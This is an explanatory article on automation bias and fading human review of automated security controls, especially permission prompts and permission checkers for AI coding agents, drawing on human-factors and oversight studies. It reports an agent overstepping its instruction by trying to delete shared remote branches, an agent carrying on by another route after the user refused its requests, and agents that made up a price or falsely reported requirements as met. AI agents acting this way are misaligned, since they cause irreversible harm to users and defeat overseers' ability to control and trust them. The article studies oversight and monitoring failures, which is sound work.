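# Automation bias and the drift from supervised to unsupervised reliance on automated security controls

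## What are automation bias and unsupervised reliance?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, or fails to report, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studied it in flight simulators during the 1990s. It has since become a concern in computer security, where software now makes many decisions about which commands may run, which alerts matter and which updates are safe to ship. Organisations normally assign people to supervise that software, but the supervision tends to become less thorough. Once nobody looks closely enough to catch the software's mistakes, the organisation is relying on it unsupervised, often without anyone having decided to.

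Suppose a developer is using a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on her machine. She has kept manual approval on, so before each command the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which she can approve or refuse. She has approved ninety-nine since the morning, nearly all to run tests or install packages. In the hundredth, the agent asks to delete several branches (parallel versions of the code) from the server her whole team uses. She had told it to clean up old branches, but she meant the ones on her laptop. The prompt looks like the other ninety-nine, and she approves it.

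The deletion is modelled on a case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which an agent given the same vague instruction tried to delete remote branches. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, adapted the case from its log of its agents' misbehaviour. The number of prompts is also realistic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day through permission prompts, and they approve 97% of the prompts. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start with a second model approving or blocking the agent's actions, and the developer sees far fewer prompts.

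### Automated security controls and four levels of reliance

That second model is an automated security control, which is software that allows, blocks, ranks or closes security-relevant events without a person deciding each one. It is a permission checker, which approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Another kind of control is the alert filter, used by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The filter closes the warnings it scores as harmless and ranks the rest by urgency for the analysts. A third kind is the automatic test that software companies run on an update before release. The update ships if it passes and waits for an engineer if it fails.

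The harm from an error depends on the control. A wrongly approved command can cause damage within seconds, a wrongly closed alert may leave an intruder undisturbed for weeks, and a faulty test can let a bad update reach every customer at once.

People can lean on such a control to different degrees, and four levels cover most arrangements.

1. A person decides every case. An engineer who signs off each release by hand works this way.
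2. The machine filters and a person decides the rest. The developer with her hundred prompts is really at this level, because Claude Code lets its agent read files and search text without asking and keeps the prompts for actions that could change something.
3. The machine decides and a person can step in. In Claude Code's automatic mode the checker rules on the riskier actions while the developer is free to watch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software passes the decision to her, a step known as escalation.
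4. The machine decides and people look afterwards or never. The self-driving company Nuro, as Anthropic reports, runs research agents overnight in automatic mode, and their finished code changes are ready for review by morning. Reviewing the code is a different job from reviewing the commands that the agents ran to produce it.

The levels describe who has the power to decide, but not whether the reliance is supervised. Reliance on a control is supervised when a person examines its decisions soon enough and closely enough to catch its mistakes, and unsupervised when nobody does. The developer had full authority to refuse the deletion, but if she approves whatever appears, the agent is in effect deciding alone. A team that reviews the agent's decisions the next morning may supervise it rather well, provided the team can still undo the mistakes. For example, it can reverse a bad edit from the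 project's history, but it can't recall a password that the agent posted on a public site.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue that having a "human in the loop", a person who validates a system's output or makes some of its decisions, does not guarantee reliable oversight.

Drift is the gradual movement from supervised to unsupervised reliance. Sometimes it is visible, as when a team switches from prompts to a permission checker. It can also happen while every setting stays the same, because a person pays less and less attention to the same prompts, and an auditor who checks only the settings will miss it.

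### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, an analyst doesn't investigate a break-in because the alert filter raised nothing. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an analyst closes an alert that the filter marked as harmless, even though the log beside it suggests otherwise. Omissions are probably the larger worry with a permission checker, since an action that it wrongly allows runs without producing a message for anyone to question. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias.

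Complacency means monitoring a system less because it has usually been right. It differs from automation bias, which affects what people accept from the system. A developer who no longer opens the record of automatic approvals is complacent. If she opens it, sees a doubtful deletion and lets it pass because the checker approved it, she is showing automation bias. In practice the two occur together, and either can cause an omission error.

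Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that follows many permission prompts. Anthropic describes it as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving. The number of prompts alone can cause it, even if the machine has no record of good performance and recommends nothing. The developer's hundredth click is mostly approval fatigue, perhaps with some automation bias, since a request from a usually competent agent implies a recommendation.

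Unsupervised reliance doesn't always involve automation bias. Someone who accepts a control's decisions without reading them may have good evidence of how often it errs on similar cases, and may be able to tolerate the consequences when it does. Their reliance is then often a sensible use of time. But someone who has merely grown used to the control behaves the same way, so an observer can't tell the two apart.

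### Miss rate and false-block rate

The evidence that would justify trust in a reviewer or control consists of two error rates. The miss rate, which engineers usually call the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that it lets through. The false-block rate, usually called the false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate actions that it stops. The invented counts below are for a permission checker that has ruled on 1,000 actions.

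| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or unauthorised | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Total | 934 | 66 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%. The false-block rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

A user of this checker would struggle to guess either figure. Of the 934 actions it allowed, 931 were fine, so in daily use its approvals look more than 99% reliable even though it lets through about one dangerous action in seven. Roughly three in four of its blocks stopped a legitimate action, so a user who mostly notices the interruptions may well conclude that the checker is too strict and loosen it.

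If a reviewer who approves everything took its place, that reviewer would be right 98% of the time and never block legitimate work, but would have a miss rate of 100%. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence for or against a reviewer, because most requests may be harmless. Measuring the miss rate requires knowing which actions were dangerous and counting how many of them were approved.

### Where the ideas come from

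Mitchell and colleagues trace the difficulty of overseeing AI agents back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task", because no person can verify in real time a computer that weighs more variables, and does so faster, than people can. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was too weak for the task to begin with.

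Bainbridge's argument that monitoring automation is an impossible task applies only partly to security. A developer who reads a single command carefully can often tell what it will delete, so reviewing one prompt is possible, and the weak point is the developer's attention. The argument fits much better when an agent issues thousands of commands overnight.

Bainbridge also observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. A permission prompt has the same defect, because people can click it without reading it.

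*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard terms for describing errors of reliance. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, and "disuse" is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. It illustrates disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

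Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. In the invented counts above, only 20 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, so a false-block rate of 5% produces almost three wrong blocks for every right one. Parasuraman and Riley also used a fourth term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever tasks remain. Designing a product that requires a hundred approvals a day from its user is arguably abuse in this sense.

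It was still unclear whether automation itself caused the errors, because people also miss things without a computer, and an omission might be ordinary inattention. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested this by comparing error rates on a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment most fully. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials, 100 events required a button press, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for another six. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

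Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Their detection rates were 59% and 97% respectively, for the same events on the same screen. The wrong directives led to even more errors. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was in front of them each time.

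Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aid improved the total but made students much worse at the cases it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented their worse performance in those cases as a warning about modern cockpit design. The tradeoff may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is more doubtful in security, because attackers look for the cases that a control gets wrong.

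Excessive trust in the aid does not explain the result very well, because the students who used it underrated it and still failed to look for themselves. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make omission errors, and that the favoured remedies, training and changes of procedure, do not address all of the causes.

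Skitka tested some of those remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside each directive, and telling participants they must check every directive made no difference to either kind of error. Participants briefed on the two kinds of error followed wrong directives an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the briefing had no effect on omissions.

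Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention when an automated task competes with others. They read the experiments as showing that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, and that simple practice does not remove it. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's briefing result suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that training can reduce commission errors but leaves people about as likely as before to miss what the machine did not flag.

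## How well do people review what they are asked to approve?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The company takes the August figure as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose 1 prompt in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses that one and nothing else, which gives an approval rate of 99.5%. Real users, at 97%, refuse six times as often. In general, if *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

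approval rate = *d* × *m* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*)

When *d* is 1 in 200, increasing the miss rate from 0 to 100% raises the approval rate by half a percentage point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on how people treat harmless requests, which they may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the agent wasting time. If two developers each review 200 prompts, including one dangerous prompt, and each refuse six, both have an approval rate of 97%. But if one refuses the dangerous prompt and the other approves it, their miss rates are 0% and 100%.

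The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The figure also excludes people who have switched the prompts off, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start that way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, a long run of approvals from one person may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is somewhat better evidence that they are inattentive to individual prompts, but reviewing a plan is very different from reviewing a command.

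### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure directly how often people miss a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

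The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's permission checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and did no worse in long sessions than in short ones.

Anthropic also reported that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the checker allowed. Subtracting these from the totals gives the number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked.

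| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the checker and the human tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone.

The gain is small partly because the testers did worse on the commands the checker missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands were evidently harder for both. A reviewer who caught half of those 116 would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%. The value of a second reviewer therefore depends on how well that person does on the cases the checker gets wrong,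 which an average catch rate doesn't measure.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to working developers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no stake in the code. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more closely, but she would also be busier and wouldn't have an evaluator watching, so it isn't clear whether developers would do better or worse. But even if they did three times as well as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

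The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people at different points in their sessions. Testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the checker the default. The announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so an outsider can't judge how obvious they were. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker stopped, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. Blanket refusal probably doesn't explain the checker's 89%, since Anthropic had earlier measured a false-block rate of 0.4% on its employees' real work. In that earlier article, the company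 also conceded that the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action by hand. The testers' average is weak evidence of how well such a person would do.

### Experiments in which reviewers did better

Other experimenters have found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven were overreach because they went beyond those tasks. The 34 participants who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions, taking about eight seconds per decision.

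How often participants caught overreach depended heavily on the action. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, and 35% let the assistant read recent bank transactions, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though many people would welcome it. If the call is excluded, the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked rises to about 68%. They approved roughly 73% of all requests, a much smaller share than Claude Code users approve, but still let through about four in ten of the actions they should have stopped.

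A second group of 35 set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the overreach. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action, but did not report feeling less in control. Yan's experiment can't show why the approval rate was higher, partly because the rules determined which prompts each person saw.

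In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers do better when the approval prompt contains more evidence. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nobody could tell from the request alone that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep private.

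Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Twenty were assigned to each of the four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
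| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the organised version, reviewers caught about three quarters of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from simply giving them the facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests and took twice as long as they did with the short description. At 33 seconds each, a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes reviewing them.

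These results show that people can catch a majority of bad requests, but only under conditions that few developers work in. Half of the requests in the Hossain experiment were unsafe, as were seven of the 18 actions in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a whole session. Someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has good reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare. The experiment with the most realistic proportion of bad requests had by far the lowest catch rate, but the tasks, the participants and the subtlety of the violations also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, object more broadly that the field's empirical work rests largely on controlled studies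 of artificial checking tasks.

### Prompts that give the reviewer too little to go on

The short description in the Hossain experiment resembles what most products offer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer the least information of the presentations compared.

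That format has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, so there was effectively no review. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even a fully attentive developer could wrongly approve that prompt. These reports show that some misses are not failures of attention, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people seldom report the disasters they prevented.

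Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. Anthropic's experiment counted a refusal as a catch, which is reasonable for a single command but generous if the agent can reach the same result another way.

### Confidence in a review that failed

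People give a permission prompt a few seconds of attention, but they can spend longer reviewing finished code and can run tests on it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's first solution was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it visibly failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. In one of these, the code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

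Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refunds task, so the average depends a good deal on which defects the researchers planted.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to run together when they talk about oversight:

- Perceived oversight is the reviewer's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked. The researchers measured it by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
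- Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see the reviewer do, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether the checking found the defect and led to a fix.

Participants were poor judges of how effective their oversight was. In 34 of the 43 failures with a valid rating (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. However, these ratings were mainly useful for comparing reviews by the same person. People who generally rated themselves higher did not check more thoroughly than those who rated themselves lower.

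In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic test. In 40 they examined a risk that the requirements raised, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong total. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and misread the evidence in the other five. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 30, and fixed two more defects by less targeted means. Much of the remaining effort went into generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work.

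Participants spent 62% of their time without typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, against 43% where they missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. They also took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. An organisation that monitors reviewers through activity logs could easily mistake careful review for idleness.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend is plausible because reviewers must know what could go wrong before they can test for it. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

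People seemed to pay closer attention briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The effect also disappears in a simple before-and-after comparison, where participants caught 39% of silent defects before encountering a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

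After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had fared. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 27.8% in the first half of the experiment to 51.4% in the second. They checked about as often as before but recognised more of the defects. Practice and the expectation of further traps may explain some of the improvement, and developers at work rarely learn so quickly what they missed.

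False confidence also appeared when researchers tried to make reviewing easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes studies of people checking an agent that looks up answers on the web. In the first study, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six runs it could not find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

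The researchers then built an interface that listed each task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and set out its assumptions. They tested it on 12 employees of a large technology company, who each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that all of the gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

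Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements misled reviewers. The marks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even when the agent mistakenly reported it as met. A reviewer who accepts a mark without opening the evidence makes a commission error, much as Skitka's students did when they followed a wrong directive even though the correct gauge was in view.

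### Watching an agent use a screen

People often supervise agents by watching them work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of supervision using dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people completed the tasks on eight of the sites alone, and on the other eight they supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types on web pages. They watched recordings of the agent's runs and could pause the recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

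In most tasks, people did better when supervising the agent than when working alone. They avoided the pre-ticked box 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% alone, and a confusingly worded question 82% of the time, compared with 45%. Tang and colleagues count an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in four of those everyone avoided the pattern under both conditions, so the results are ten improvements, four ties and two declines.

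The supervisors did better even though they reported noticing manipulation less often. They reported noticing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Eight said they missed some of the agent's actions on the page because they kept switching between the page and the agent's written plan. Supervisors were protected mainly by their caution, since they tended to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

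Some of this success was also due to the agent. In the researchers' earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided eleven of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Human decisions mattered most in those five cases, which also had the worst results in the supervised runs. The supervisors avoided the manipulation about 80% of the time for the pre-ticked box and the confusing question, but only 50% when a site pressed for unnecessary personal information, 33% when it disguised relevant information, and 25% when it misleadingly implied that they had to register.

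## Why does scrutiny fade with repetition?

Several things could explain why the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, the most obvious being tiredness. Attention declines during a long watch. People miss rare things more often than common ones, respond less to a warning they have seen before, and watch a machine less closely once it has a good record. They may also decide, sometimes correctly, that a check isn't worth the time, or lose the skill that a good check requires.

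Researchers have tested how repetition and rarity affect security decisions. The evidence on long periods of monitoring and on trust in reliable machines comes from outside security, mostly from radar and cockpit tasks. The argument about the value of a check rests on a calculation, and little of the research on lost skill covers security.

### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which an observer watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank background, like the hand of a clock, and had to report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.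 On some tasks it can begin within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

Psychologists still disagree about why scrutiny fades. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant theory is that a demanding task gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. A rival theory is that the mind wanders.

They also disagree about what changes in the observer. Observers may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a double step from a single one. They may adopt a stricter criterion, wanting more evidence before they report anything. Or they may have more lapses, moments when they aren't attending at all. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found all three, and later studies with the same method that found only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The difference matters for security work because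 a break might cure lapses but may do little for an analyst who has become reluctant to raise an alarm.

Mackworth's test is more like watching an agent's log scroll past than answering permission prompts. The Sustained Attention to Response Task, another laboratory task that Hemmerich and colleagues list, is closer to answering prompts. People press a key for almost every item and must hold back when a rare exception appears. Similarly, a developer who approves nearly every prompt can easily click before she has finished reading. But neither task requires people to work out what a command would do, and a developer can usually set her own pace, so Mackworth's half-hour is a poor guide to how long she can review prompts well.

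### Rare dangers

Airport screeners and radiologists spend most of their time looking for things that aren't there. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures somewhat like X-rayed luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 people, who each searched 1,400 arrays of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer. The results below are for the ten who could not change an answer after giving it.

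| Arrays containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

The last two columns follow from the two before them, using the standard formulas of signal detection theory:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

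The hit rate is the share of tools found, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means people can better tell an array with a tool from one without. A higher *c* means they demand more evidence before they answer "present". These values are approximate because they come from group averages, but they show that people became much less willing to report a tool while remaining equally able to recognise one.

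The same pattern appears across the wider research. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ detectably from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use.

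A stricter criterion can be reasonable when targets are rare. If *p* is the share of cases with a target, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to answer "present" only when the evidence favours a target by at least (1 − *p*) / *p* to one. That is 1 to 1 when half the cases have a target and 49 to 1 when 2% do. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 2% is back to 1 to 1, and many security misses are at least that bad. People seem to adjust less readily to stakes than to rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and frequency had opposing effects, the effect of frequency was stronger.

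Fleck and Mitroff had a different objection to the original finding. They let another ten people press a key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, these people missed 8% of the tools when half of the arrays contained one and 27% when only 2% did, much like the first group. After corrections, the rates fell to 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Many of the misses were evidently hasty keypresses by people who had noticed the tool. But in newer results from Wolfe's team, people who incurred a penalty for answering too fast still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that watching the clock may have distracted those people from the search.

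Even if Fleck and Mitroff are right, their result is little comfort for permission prompts, because an approved command can run at once. A developer who realises a second later that she has deleted her team's branches can't take the click back.

Feedback also matters, since Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They attribute this to the rarity of targets, which means that nearly all of the feedback confirms there was nothing to find. A developer can get similar apparent confirmation even for a wrong approval, because the command works and she may not hear for weeks that it also exposed a password.

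A particular kind of danger can be rare even when danger in general is not. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players looked for 78 types of forbidden item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Dangerous commands also come in many forms, so a reviewer who is used to refusing one kind may still miss another that she has hardly ever seen.

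Simulated security tasks suggest that people miss more threats when threats are rare. Carnegie Mellon University reports a simulation of video surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when two occurred in two hours, and about 25% when 25 occurred. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. In a simulated email inbox, attacks were also more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the messages.

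These results imply that when an automated security filter removes most of the danger before a person sees it, the remaining danger is easier to miss because it is rarer. Suppose that 2,000 requests include ten dangerous ones and that a reviewer working alone misses three. If a filter then removes nine of the ten and the reviewer's miss rate doubles to 60%, an average of 0.6 dangerous requests get through instead of three. The filter is still well worth having, but the reviewer now stops an average of 0.4 dangerous requests instead of seven, while reading nearly as much.

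### Repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have met before. It can happen without tiredness, and it is specific to the thing repeated, so someone who no longer notices a familiar warning may still notice a new one. It can begin almost immediately. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, by the security technologist Schneier, quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, which found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning.

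That experiment covered a single laboratory session, whereas Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five consecutive days in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Each day, participants lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour and rated the severity of warnings on a screen. They saw 20 of the warnings four times daily in a fixed form and another 20 in four variations, which added a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in new pictures so they could separate habituation to a repeated image from general fatigue.

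Brain responses to the warnings and the number of points on the screen where people's eyes came to rest both fell within each session and over the week. The average number of points dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the varied warnings.

Less attention needn't mean worse decisions, because a person can recognise a warning at a glance and still respond correctly. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, on students' own phones. For three weeks, 102 students visited an app store every weekday to install and rank three apps. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had to pass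 a quiz on these four permissions, and they knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

The warning always looked the same for 55 of the students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. By the end, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among students with the fixed warning and 76% among those with the varied one.

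In the researchers' statistical model, each additional fixed warning multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 0.973, a change too small to notice from one warning to the next. But an average student saw about 71 warnings in the three weeks, and after 71 fixed warnings the odds fall to roughly one seventh of their original value. With varied warnings the multiplier was about 0.988, which leaves a little over two fifths of the original odds after the same number.

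This is the best evidence that repetition weakens a security decision, partly because the study's design makes some other explanations unlikely. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so the warnings are very unlikely to have exhausted them. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the danger wasn't rare either.

Another possible explanation is that the students concluded the warnings were false alarms, since none of the apps did any harm. Vance and colleagues answer that the students with varied warnings had the same harmless experience and still refused more apps. That is a good answer for the difference between the groups, but it doesn't rule out a "crying wolf" effect in both, since refusals fell even among students whose warnings kept changing.

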